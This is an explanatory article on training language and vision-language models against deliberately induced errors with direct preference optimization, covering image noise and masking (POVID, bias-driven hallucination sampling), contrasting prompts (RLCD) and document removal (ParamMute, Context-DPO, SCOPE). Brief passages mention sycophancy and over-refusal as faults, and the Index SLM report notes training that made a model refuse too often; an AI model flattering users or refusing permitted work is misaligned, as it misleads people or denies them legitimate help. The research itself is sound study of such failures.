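# Inducing a model's default errors and using them as negative training examples

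## What does it mean to train a model against errors it was led to make?

Training against induced errors corrects a language model using wrong answers that developers have deliberately caused it to give. A developer first makes the model's answer worse, for instance by blurring the picture it has to describe, hiding the document it should rely on, or having a user suggest a false answer. The developer then pairs the worse answer with a better one and trains the model to favour the better one. Researchers have applied the method to hallucination (statements that the image, the supplied text or the facts do not support), sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user even when this makes the answer less accurate) and over-refusal (declining requests that a model could safely answer).

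The method is appealing because nobody has to read the two answers and decide which is better, but it is less clear what the model learns. It may start to use evidence it used to neglect, or it may only learn to avoid the wording and style that happen to mark answers about blurred pictures.

### A table with no chair

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures. Given a photograph of a dining table with no chairs, it might describe "a dining table with four chairs" because tables usually come with chairs in its training data. This answer is the model's default, meaning the answer it tends to give based on patterns in its training data when it does not use the evidence in its input.

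The photograph is hypothetical, but models have long made this error. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), nearly all the captioning models invented dining tables more often than any other object. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, counted the objects that four models wrongly added to photographs that did contain a dining table. On average, between 56% and 66% of those objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in the image collection. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) gives an example of the reverse association, in which a model reported a dining table because there was a chair.

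Newer models still do this. For *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one member of a familiar pair from real photographs, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and asked models about the missing object. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, answered 48.0% of these questions correctly, and its predecessor Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% correctly. Many of the questions were leading, so the figures do not estimate how often the models err in ordinary use.

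A model can make a default error even when it has the visual evidence for the right answer, because it underuses that evidence. *CounterCount* (2026) describes a test of 16 models on synthetic pictures in which a familiar subject has an unusual number of some feature. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual count. When the experimenters steered the models' attention towards the relevant part of the picture, the answers moved towards the true number.

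### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is one input with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Training should make the rejected response less likely and the chosen response more likely relative to it. For the photograph, the chosen response might be "a dining table in an otherwise empty room" and the rejected response "a dining table with four chairs".

Ordinarily, a person or a model has to judge which answers are better. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) describes one dataset in which crowdworkers compared pairs of answers to produce 10,000 preferences, and another in which GPT-4V graded answers from twelve models to produce 80,000.

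The most common way to train on such pairs in this field is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. It uses two copies of the same model. The policy is the copy in training, and the reference model is a frozen copy that records where training began. For one pair, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

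$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log R_c - \beta \log R_r\right), \qquad R_c = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}, \qquad R_r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the input (the photograph and the question), *y_c* the chosen response and *y_r* the rejected one. π_θ(*y_c* | *x*) and π_ref(*y_c* | *x*) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the whole chosen response. Their ratio, *R_c*, measures how far training has raised or lowered that response's probability, and *R_r* does the same for the rejected response. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and its output acts as the model's implied probability that the chosen response is better. The constant β sets how closely the policy should stay to the reference model, because with a large β, a small shift in probabilities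 is enough to lower the loss.

At the first step the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of the empty-room answer and halves that of the four-chairs answer, the expression in brackets becomes 0.139, σ gives 0.535, and the loss drops to 0.626.

The loss would be the same if the good answer had become half as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the bad answer's further, and that it is unclear where the lost probability goes.

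Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how strongly each pair affects the model's update. The effect is stronger when the policy ranks the rejected response above the preferred one, and it fades once the ranking is right by a wide margin. When they removed this weighting, the model's output degenerated.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that both copies must score both responses, although developers can run the reference model once in advance and store its scores. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning tends to give slightly better results, but DPO is still widely used because it is simple and lets developers try new data quickly.

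### Getting the label for free

Suppose the developer blurs the photograph and asks the question again. With less visual information, the model relies more on patterns learned in training and is more likely to mention chairs. If blurring reliably makes answers worse, no person or judging model needs to compare the answers. The developer uses the answer to the blurred photograph as the rejected response and a better answer as the chosen one, either one already on file or the model's own answer to the sharp photograph. The developer then computes the loss on this pair with the sharp photograph as *x*.

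The blur is the inducing condition, the answer it produces is the induced error, and the sharp photograph is the clean input. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLCD* that this kind of labelling is more accurate as well as cheaper. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so an automatic judge produces noisy rankings of them, whereas two answers obtained under opposed conditions differ more clearly.

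Developers have several ways to induce an error:

- They can degrade the evidence, by adding noise or blur to the photograph.
- They can remove it, by blocking the model's access to most of the image or leaving out the document on which a text answer should rest.
- They can slant the prompt, by asking what colour the chairs are or by instructing the model to answer badly.
- They can alter the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes on the way to an answer, and push them in a direction associated with the fault.
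- They can put the clean question to a weaker model and assume that its answer is worse.

Taking errors from a weaker model is a borderline case, because the model in training did not make them. It belongs here because the labels also require no annotation. *DCRM* (2025), a study of how to measure the quality of preference pairs, describes datasets that always take the chosen response from the stronger model.

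Another technique is to ask a second model to write mistakes into a good answer. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, used both techniques. They gave GPT-4V 17,000 correct answers and told it to add objects that often occur together, change the relations between objects, or alter attributes such as colour. In one example, GPT-4V added fishing poles to a description of two men in a boat with a television. They then added noise to the images so that the model being trained made its own errors.

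*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) is a more recent case of written mistakes. It defines five types of error, produces 3,000 flawed examples, and trains a separate model on them to write the rejected halves of 18,654 pairs. Writing the errors lets developers control what goes wrong. However, these errors reflect a guess about how the model fails, whereas an induced error comes from the model's own probabilities.

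### On-policy and off-policy data

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines preference data as on-policy when the responses come from the model in training or a recent version of it, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination in vision-language models, uses a looser test that suits induced errors better. It counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability for the same image and prompt. An induced error comes from the model in training but under altered conditions, so it can fail this test. The four chairs probably pass, because the model might well mention them when it describes the sharp photograph, but a remark about how blurry the picture is would not.

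*P$^2$-DPO* argues for on-policy data because the model can stop learning from a preference pair if the reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability. Once the policy gives that response any more probability, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's becomes very large, and the gradient from the pair vanishes. This somewhat overstates the problem, since the ratio is 1 for every response at the first step, however improbable the response, so the model does learn something from the pair before the gradient vanishes.

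Experiments support the same conclusion, though. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, a 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on a different model's responses, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. Poor data probably doesn't explain the difference, since the model that supplied those responses improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses.

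*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for plain imitation, which uses no rejected responses. Training on a stronger model's captions raised a measure of how often answers contained a hallucination from 31.2 to 62.7, while training on captions built from the model's own outputs lowered it to 15.4. One explanation is that the stronger model's captions mention details the weaker model cannot detect, which trains it to assert things without visual evidence.

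The question is still open. Lambert points to two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took every chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model and every rejected response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. According to delta learning, the theory behind that choice, the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

### What the free label takes for granted

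The induced answer must be worse than the chosen one. A light blur may leave the model's description correct, and training then makes a correct answer less likely. If the chosen response is the model's own answer to the sharp photograph, it may already include the chairs. Zhou, Cui and colleagues avoided this by using existing reference answers as the chosen responses.

The induced error must also resemble one that the model makes unprompted. Zhou, Cui and colleagues show that the useful range of noise can be narrow. They gave their model an image with a knife and a plate and had it complete the words "There are a knife and". With moderate noise in the image, "fork" became more likely than "plate", which is the kind of habit they wanted to expose. With more noise, the most likely word was "pixel". Given a clear photograph, the model has no tendency to mention pixels, so training it not to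 do so doesn't stop it from naming forks and chairs that aren't there. Amirloo and colleagues raise the same objection to garbled answers, which the model was already unlikely to give.

Finally, the two responses should differ mainly in the error. Otherwise the model can lower the loss by learning a shortcut, some other feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how easily this happens when one fixed model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. If the first uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time.

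They then trained a small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on two kinds of data. A dataset with responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Datasets with responses from a single pair of models lowered the score by 0.14 points on average, even though the larger model in each pair wrote better answers. Induced errors risk the same problem, because a single inducing condition may have produced every rejected response in the dataset.

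### How the method developed

The idea emerged in text models in 2023, when Yang and colleagues generated pairs of responses from contrasting prompts and labelled them by the prompt used. Early in 2024, Zhou, Cui and colleagues extended it to images by distorting them. Later that year, Amirloo and colleagues instead blocked the model's attention to parts of the image, a technique they named bias-driven hallucination sampling. In 2025, the delta learning hypothesis supported using a weaker model to generate rejected responses, and the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 adopted this approach at scale. Work in 2026 has focused on the quality of the pairs. *P$^2$-DPO* and *CroCo* argue for using responses that the model in training would produce, and Curci and colleagues show what can go wrong when the preferred responses all come from one fixed source and the rejected ones from another.

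## How is a vision-language model made to answer without using the image?

A developer can damage the image, or leave it intact and hide most of its encoded form from the language model. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues took the first approach by adding noise to the pixels, and Amirloo and colleagues at Apple took the second. Both groups trained LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the scores are out of date. The experiments still show how the method of inducing errors affects which errors the model makes, and what changes when a model is trained on them.

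### Why the model falls back on text habits

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a language model processes those vectors along with the words of the question. Li and colleagues describe building one in three steps. Developers first train the encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then train the two together on captioned images so that the language model can describe the encoder's output. Finally, they train the combined model on questions and answers about images.

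The language model is trained on far more text in the first step than images in the other two. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, suggest that this imbalance is a major cause of hallucination. They treat the finished model as a mixture of what it learned from text alone and what it learned from images paired with text. What it learned from text dominates when the picture is poor or of a kind that the later training hardly covered. To illustrate this, they added increasing noise to the encoded picture of a bear. The word "bear" became less likely, while "person", "man", "people" and "woman" became more likely and eventually overtook it.

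The later training on images seems to add its own defaults to those learned from text. Li and colleagues looked at the objects that four models invented when describing photographs from MSCOCO, the image collection behind most of the models' visual training data. On average, between 42% and 55% of the invented objects in a picture were among the ten most common objects in that collection.

The tendency persists in models newer than those of 2024. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a test of eleven models that used the same images but varied the phrasing of the questions. All eleven did worse on questions written directly from the image, which have fewer clues in their wording. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews earlier diagnostic studies, including one in which some answers stayed the same even when the image was completely blurred. It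 adds that benchmarks reward answering from the text, because the answer that the text makes likely is often correct.

### Adding noise to the pixels

Zhou and colleagues called their method POVID. Its first stage trains on the errors that GPT-4V wrote into correct answers, and its second stage adds errors that the model makes when it looks at a noisy picture. The program mixes the picture with random noise in small steps, and the result after *N* steps is

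$$\tilde{v} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_N}\, v + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_N}\, \epsilon$$

Here *v* is the picture's pixel values, ε is normally distributed noise, and ᾱ_*N* is a number that shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps *N* grows. POVID uses 500 steps. Under the noise schedule in its public code, this gives the picture a weight of about 0.86 and the noise about 0.50, so a person can still recognise the scene. At 1,000 steps the weights would be about 0.29 and 0.96.

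The model does not write a free answer to the noisy picture. It predicts one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and before each prediction the program supplies the correct answer up to that point. The rejected response is the string of these predictions. Suppose that the chosen response is "a dining table in an otherwise empty room". The predictions might run as follows:

| Correct words supplied | Model's prediction | Correct next word |
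|---|---|---|
| a dining table | with | in |
| a dining table in | a | an |
| a dining table in an | open | otherwise |
| a dining table in an otherwise | empty | empty |
| a dining table in an otherwise empty | room | room |

The rejected response would then contain "a dining table with a open empty room". The prediction "with" could have led to "with four chairs", but the program supplies "in" instead before it requests the next token, so the model can't produce the several consecutive words that make up the default error.

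Zhou and colleagues chose this procedure so that the two responses would differ mainly in the words that depend on the picture. Amirloo and colleagues found that it often produced nonsense. The correct answer to one question was "The jetliner in the image is blue and red." With 300 steps of noise, the procedure produced "blue. red." The model predicted a full stop after "blue" and then, given the correct words "blue and", predicted "red". With 500 steps, the answer began "The imageliner", presumably because the model predicted "image" where the correct token was "jet" and then, given "jet", predicted "liner".

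The remarks about blur arise instead because the noise itself is visible. When Amirloo and colleagues let the model write longer passages about pictures with 500 steps of noise, it answered that the jetliner was not visible because of "pixelation" and that a picture of Big Ben showed a pixelated texture. These are fair descriptions of the noisy pictures, so the model was still using the image. The right amount of noise also varies from picture to picture. At 300 steps, the model could still identify Big Ben, but it described a photograph of a street sign as "quite blurry".

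The published method and its code also differ in how they use the induced error. The loss that Zhou and colleagues published uses the probability of the induced error given the noisy picture. Training on it makes the error less likely when the picture is noisy, but not necessarily when the picture is clear. Amirloo and colleagues followed the public code, which they describe as averaging two ordinary DPO losses, both computed with the clear picture. One loss uses the error GPT-4V wrote as the rejected response, and the other uses the induced error.

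### Hiding most of the encoded image

Amirloo and colleagues designed bias-driven hallucination sampling to avoid both problems. The method hides most of the encoder's output vectors from the language model and doesn't change the pixels. For each vector, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the model can attend to that vector only if the number is at least 0.99. If the encoder produces 2,000 vectors, the model can attend to about 20.

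The threshold is so high because LLaVA 1.6 encodes a picture both whole and in tiles, so many of the vectors carry overlapping information. The remaining 1% helps keep the errors realistic. With a threshold of 0.99, the model described Big Ben as a tall, narrow tower that appeared to be a church steeple, whereas with the whole image hidden it described a hand holding a smartphone. It didn't mention blur in either case, because a missing vector doesn't look like damage. When asked to read the street sign with the whole image hidden, it answered "Main Street" and "Elm Street", which are very common street names in the United States.

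The second change is that the model continues from a random point in each sentence instead of predicting single tokens. Take a chosen response of two sentences: "The photo shows a dining table in an otherwise empty room. The floor is made of wood." The procedure might run like this:

1. The program cuts each sentence at a random point, here after "a dining table" and after "The floor is".
2. The model, with most of the image hidden, continues the first sentence from the cut until it reaches a full stop. It might write "with four chairs around it."
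3. For the second sentence, the program supplies the correct first sentence, without the chairs, followed by "The floor is". The model might write "covered by a red rug."
4. The program joins the two results: "The photo shows a dining table with four chairs around it. The floor is covered by a red rug."

The model can now finish the phrase about the chairs. Each sentence starts from correct text, so an error in one does not lead to more errors in the next, and the rejected response stays close to the chosen one in structure and style.

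Answers that begin with "yes" or "no" need another rule. Suppose the question is "Are there any chairs?" and the chosen response is "No, the table stands alone." If the model has to continue from "No, the", it can give a correct answer without any image, because "No" already answers the question. The program therefore replaces "yes" or "no" at the start of a sentence with its opposite half of the time. The model might then continue "Yes, the" with "table has four chairs." In these cases the program writes the initial error, and the model supplies only the explanation that follows.

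Finally, the program checks that the two responses differ in meaning. If the cut in the first sentence falls after "otherwise empty", for example, the model will probably write "room" and reproduce the chosen response. A separate model turns each response into a vector, and the program measures the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity is 0.97 or higher, the program tries again with a new mask and new cuts. On the fifth and last attempt, the model writes the whole response without the chosen one to guide it, and the program accepts the result however similar it is.

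More than 74% of the responses passed this check on the first attempt, and more than 90% had passed after four. About 7% were still too similar after the fifth attempt, even with the whole image hidden. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that these answers were easy to guess or that the model had memorised them, since the images came from its training data.

The check does not establish whether a response is wrong. When the team used noisy pictures instead of the mask, more than 99% of the responses passed, mostly because they mentioned the blur. A correct description can also pass if it includes different details.

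### What the benchmarks measure

POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half are about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The questions fall into three groups according to how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. The last group tests the error in the dining-table example. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), each group has 500 images with six questions per image. The even split matters because some early models answered "yes" to nearly every question. In the random group, the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions and got 54% right.

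Some of the answers in POPE's key are wrong. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 answers that POPE had marked as incorrect and found the key wrong or disputable in about 20 of them. *RePOPE* (2025) relabels all the images, which noticeably changes the ranking of models. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

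*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced MMHALBench, which tests open-ended answers to 96 questions about matters such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the picture. Its designers kept questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the picture, using a list of the objects in it and a human-written reference answer. The designers found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer contained a hallucination. However, Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with 21 of the 96 scores in a comparison of two models. In one case, the grader marked a correct count of four people as a hallucination. They therefore made MMHALBench-V, in which the grader also sees the picture.

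LLaVABench-in-the-Wild is a test of general helpfulness, with 60 questions about 24 images. A grading model compares each answer with a reference answer.

Object recall is the share of the objects known to be in a picture that the model mentions when asked to describe it in detail. Invented objects do not affect the score, so a model that correctly lists the table, the lamp and the window scores the same even if it also mentions four chairs that are not there.

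CHAIR does count invented objects. One version gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, but this score depends heavily on caption length. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

### What training on the errors changed

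Zhou and colleagues tested each half of POVID on LLaVA 1.5. Training on errors from noisy pictures alone cut the share of captions with an invented object from 66.8% to 50.4%. Training on GPT-4V's errors alone cut it to 39.6%, and using both cut it to 31.8%. They did not report caption lengths with these results, so shorter captions may explain part of the improvement. POPE accuracy fell slightly with noisy pictures alone, from 85.90 to 85.19, although they wrote that the noisy pictures improved results on every benchmark.

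Amirloo and colleagues ran a broader comparison on LLaVA 1.6-7B, using 5,000 examples from the POVID dataset and varying only the rejected responses. "Offline" means the original model produced all the errors before training began, and "online" means the model produced new errors as it trained. The noise row uses the same sentence-by-sentence procedure as the masks.

| Source of the rejected responses | POPE | MMHALBench-V | LLaVABench | Object recall |
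|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| Noisy image, offline | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 75.16 |
| Masked image, offline | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.58 |
| Masked image, online | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.09 |
| Errors written by GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| GPT-4V errors plus POVID-style distortion | 88.33 | 2.64 | 80.15 | 69.39 |

The offline mask improved POPE, LLaVABench and object recall, but not MMHALBench-V, the only one of the four that grades open-ended answers specifically for hallucination. The MMHALBench-V score fell from 2.75 to 2.71, or about four points in total across 96 questions, which is too small to count as harm. The model got better at answering whether an object was present and mentioned more of the objects in a picture, but there was no sign that its open-ended answers contained fewer false statements. The main comparison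 has no CHAIR score to settle this, because the team considered the measure too noisy.

The online mask did better than GPT-4V's errors on all four measures, without help from a stronger model. This fits the case for on-policy data, because the rejected responses track the model's current behavior. However, the lead on MMHALBench-V is only 0.06, and the team reported each method's best result from many training settings, without error bars, so small differences deserve little weight.

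Masking the image worked better than adding noise to it. With everything else equal, switching from noise to a mask raised the MMHALBench-V score from 2.48 to 2.71 and the LLaVABench score from 84.53 to 86.33, while POPE and recall barely changed. Keeping the rejected response close to the chosen one also helped. When the model instead wrote its whole answer freely from the same masked image, the MMHALBench-V score fell from 2.71 to 2.51.

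Amirloo and colleagues tested POVID-style distortion only as an addition to GPT-4V's errors, and it lowered every score except POPE. Zhou and colleagues had found that the same addition helped LLaVA 1.5. Amirloo and colleagues attribute the difference to the broken phrases, but that cannot be the whole explanation. When they combined GPT-4V's errors with fluent answers to noisy pictures instead, the model scored lower on MMHALBench-V (2.45) than it did with the broken phrases (2.64).

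### How much of the gain comes from hiding the image?

The comparison lacks an obvious control, in which the model writes the rejected responses while seeing the picture clearly. Amirloo and colleagues come close in a supplementary experiment that repeats the noise version with 100 steps instead of 500. By the schedule in the code, the picture then has a weight of 0.998 and the noise 0.058, so the picture is almost unchanged. Training on these responses still raised the POPE score to 88.50 and object recall to 75.47, nearly as much as the offline mask did.

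Most of the improvement on those two measures therefore seems not to depend on weakening the image. It may come from training the model to prefer the reference answers to its own text. Swapping "yes" and "no" may also explain it, since POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, but the model trained on freely written answers, without any swaps, reached 88.70. The mask does appear to matter for the other two measures. With 100 steps of noise, the model scored 2.48 on MMHALBench-V and 82.46 on LLaVABench, both below its scores with the offline mask.

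Pi and colleagues ran the missing control, which trains the model against its ordinary answers to clear images. Their method, Bootstrapped Preference Optimization, weakens the image by adding noise to the image encoder's vectors, and uses existing reference answers as the chosen responses. They tested LLaVA 1.5-7B on MM-Vet, which covers general skills such as recognition, reading text and arithmetic. The original model scored 31.7. Training against its answers to clear images raised the score to 32.4, and training against its answers to weakened images raised it to 34.3. Weakening the image therefore accounted for 1.9 of the 2.6 points gained, although MM-Vet does not measure hallucination directly.

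The full method also trains on errors that the language model writes into reference answers. It lowered the share of responses with a hallucinated object from 45.9% to 31.9%, but this result does not show how much training on each kind of error contributed.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, built preference pairs without reference answers. For each of 6,000 unlabelled photographs, their method, STIC, obtains the chosen response by giving the model a long list of instructions for writing a detailed description. For about half of the rejected responses, STIC prompts the model to invent details, for example by asking for "imaginative objects that may exist in the scene". For the rest, it distorts the photograph's colours or lowers its resolution.

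Changing the colours does not make a model ignore the image. In one example, the model described a skier in a purple jacket under a purple sky. The original jacket was blue and yellow, but the model was probably describing the altered picture correctly. Such a response is false for the original photograph, so it can serve as the rejected half of a pair, but it doesn't show what the model would say from habit. Lowering the resolution has the same drawback as adding noise. In another example, the rejected response remarked that the background was blurred.

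STIC raised LLaVA 1.6's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, from 68.9% to 75.3%. When Deng and colleagues trained only on the chosen responses, accuracy reached 71.8%. The rejected responses therefore contributed about half of the gain, but the experiment does not separate the effect of altering the pictures from that of prompting the model to invent details. None of the seven benchmarks in their main results was designed to measure hallucination.

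## How are a text model's defaults brought out?

With no picture to blur, a developer can bring out a text model's default answers by changing the prompt, the document the model should rely on, the model's activations, or the choice of model. These changes don't all produce the same kind of error. For example, a model without its document answers from memory, while a model told to be harmful is following an instruction.

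### Contrasting prompts

To make a preference pair with RLCD, Yang and colleagues make two copies of a conversation that needs a reply. Just before the reply, they insert a short description in brackets of the response they want, harmless in one copy and harmful in the other. The same model continues both copies, and the program labels the reply from the harmless copy as chosen and the other as rejected, without examining either. Yang and colleagues then train a separate model to predict these labels and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, rather than DPO.

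In one conversation, the user wanted to spread a claim about somebody. The model's two ordinary replies both went along with the plan. When the model wrote from two contrasting descriptions, one reply called the plan a bad idea and the other began "By all means, please do". The descriptions should differ as little as possible apart from the intended quality, because the model could learn any other difference as a shortcut.

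Yang and colleagues mainly compared their method with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model scores two ordinary replies to the same prompt. They generated training data with LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, but trained only the 7-billion model. For each task, people compared 200 pairs of final outputs and GPT-4 compared 1,000. The human scores for the two methods add up to 9, so a score of 4.50 is a tie.

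| Quality judged | RLCD's human score, 7B data | RLCD's human score, 30B data | GPT-4 preferred RLCD, 7B data | GPT-4 preferred RLCD, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 4.71 | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 4.64 | 4.50 | 71.0% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness on ordinary requests | 5.88 | 4.51 | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| Quality of story outlines | 5.97 | 4.76 | 78.5% | 35.9% |

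RLCD was clearly better than RLAIF with the smaller model's data, but the two were close with the larger model's data, and GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's story outlines. Much of RLCD's lead with the smaller model seems to come from how badly that model judged replies. Yang and colleagues checked both methods' preference models against 2,000 human judgements. On harmlessness, the RLAIF model trained on 7B data agreed with people only 35.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The RLCD model agreed 52.4% of the time, so RLCD's automatic labels did not produce a reliable preference model for harmlessness either.

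Another experiment kept RLCD's replies but had the LLaMA model relabel them. With data from the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the version trained on automatic labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons and 88.8% of outline comparisons. With data from the 30B model, those figures fell to 54.6% and 36.4%. Current models are far better judges than either LLaMA, so automatic labels are probably no longer much more accurate, though they are still cheaper.

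It is also unclear how much the rejected replies contributed. Yang and colleagues trained another model only to imitate the replies to the positive prompts. With data from a 7B model, people rated RLCD and this imitation model almost equally harmless (4.51 against 4.49), but rated RLCD much more helpful on ordinary requests (5.73 against 3.27). The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rejected replies, because the imitation model was also trained without reinforcement learning.

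A harmful reply that a model writes on instruction may differ from what it writes by default. Developers can avoid this mismatch by altering the prompt only for the chosen response, so that the rejected response is the model's actual default. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training in which a system prompt leads the model to write a refusal, and the model's ordinary answer is the rejected response. The developers also tried refusals written by people, but the model assigned that wording low probability, and training on it made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities.

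### Taking the document away

Many applications give a language model a document and ask it to answer from that document. The model's default is to answer from parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its weights. A developer can bring out this default by asking the question without the document, a setup known as closed-book. The developer then restores the document to the prompt and trains the model on a pair of answers, with the closed-book answer as the rejected response and an answer that the document supports as the chosen one.

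The procedure fails if the model remembers the right answer, or if it has no settled belief and guesses differently each time. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, describe a filter that deals with both problems:

1. They ask the model the same question several times without the document.
2. They take the most common answer as the model's belief, and drop the question if that answer appears in fewer than half of the attempts.
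3. GPT-4o and another large model, GLM-4-plus, compare the belief with the document and the reference answer. A question stays in the dataset only if the two agree on whether there is a conflict.

Huang and colleagues applied the filter to 52,682 questions from six public datasets. About 60% of the questions remained, and the model's belief conflicted with the document in 7,318 of them, or 14% of the original total. Most of the stable beliefs were compatible with the document, so a developer who used every closed-book answer as a rejected response would often be training against a correct answer. Huang and colleagues used the filter to build a test of faithfulness to documents, but it would also be suitable for supplying rejected responses.

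In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) ensured a conflict by making the documents false. They had GPT-4 write passages containing true facts about popular subjects, then replaced names in the passages. In one altered passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. The chosen response to a question about who is head of state of Moore's country ends with Komšić, and the rejected one ends with Charles III.

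Bi and colleagues used a program, not a model, to write the rejected responses they call "stubborn". The program filled sentence templates with the true facts. A model probably knows facts about popular subjects, but this method doesn't show whether the model being trained would give those answers, or word them that way.

Training on these pairs had a large effect. The table shows how often four models gave the document's answer when the passage contained one false fact or several. "Imitation" means training on the chosen responses alone.

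| Model | One false fact: original | Imitation | Context-DPO | Several false facts: original | Imitation | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 38.8% | 39.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 21.7% | 23.5% | 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 14.1% | 13.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 10.0% | 11.5% | 54.9% |

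Imitation barely changed the scores. This suggests that the rejected responses were essential, but it could also mean that the imitation training was too light. The improvement carried over to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where the average rose from 55% to 94%. But the passages in that test also had their answers swapped for false ones, so the models may have learned the narrow rule that an unexpected name in a passage is the right answer.

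The trained models had not simply lost the true facts, since no score moved by more than 2.2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions without any document. It is less clear that the original behavior was a fault. When the passage contained one false fact, GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time, followed it in only 12.1% of cases. A model may be right to reject a passage that names the wrong president, but this test counts that as a failure.

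Summaries and other long texts need a different approach, because they have no single answer to replace. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, mix a model that has the source with one that does not. They first fine-tune a model on half of their examples. For the other half, the two models write a flawed text together, one token at a time:

$$y_t \sim \begin{cases} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \alpha \\ p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, c) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \end{cases}$$

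The fine-tuned model p_θ₀ conditions its prediction of the next token *y_t* on both the source *c* and the text so far, *y_{<t}*. The original model p_LM conditions only on the text so far, so it continues fluently with whatever its training data makes likely. The resulting text is the rejected response, and the human-written reference text is the chosen one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

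One source table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, who took office on December 1, 1874. With α at 0, the text was correct. With α at 0.3, it read "Daniel P. Chamberlain was elected as governor in 1854." In the text at 0.5, Chamberlain was the 7th governor, had served in Congress and had taken office in 1974. At 0.6, the text began with "Tags:", a leftover from web pages, and at 0.8 it was about a Japanese amateur astronomer.

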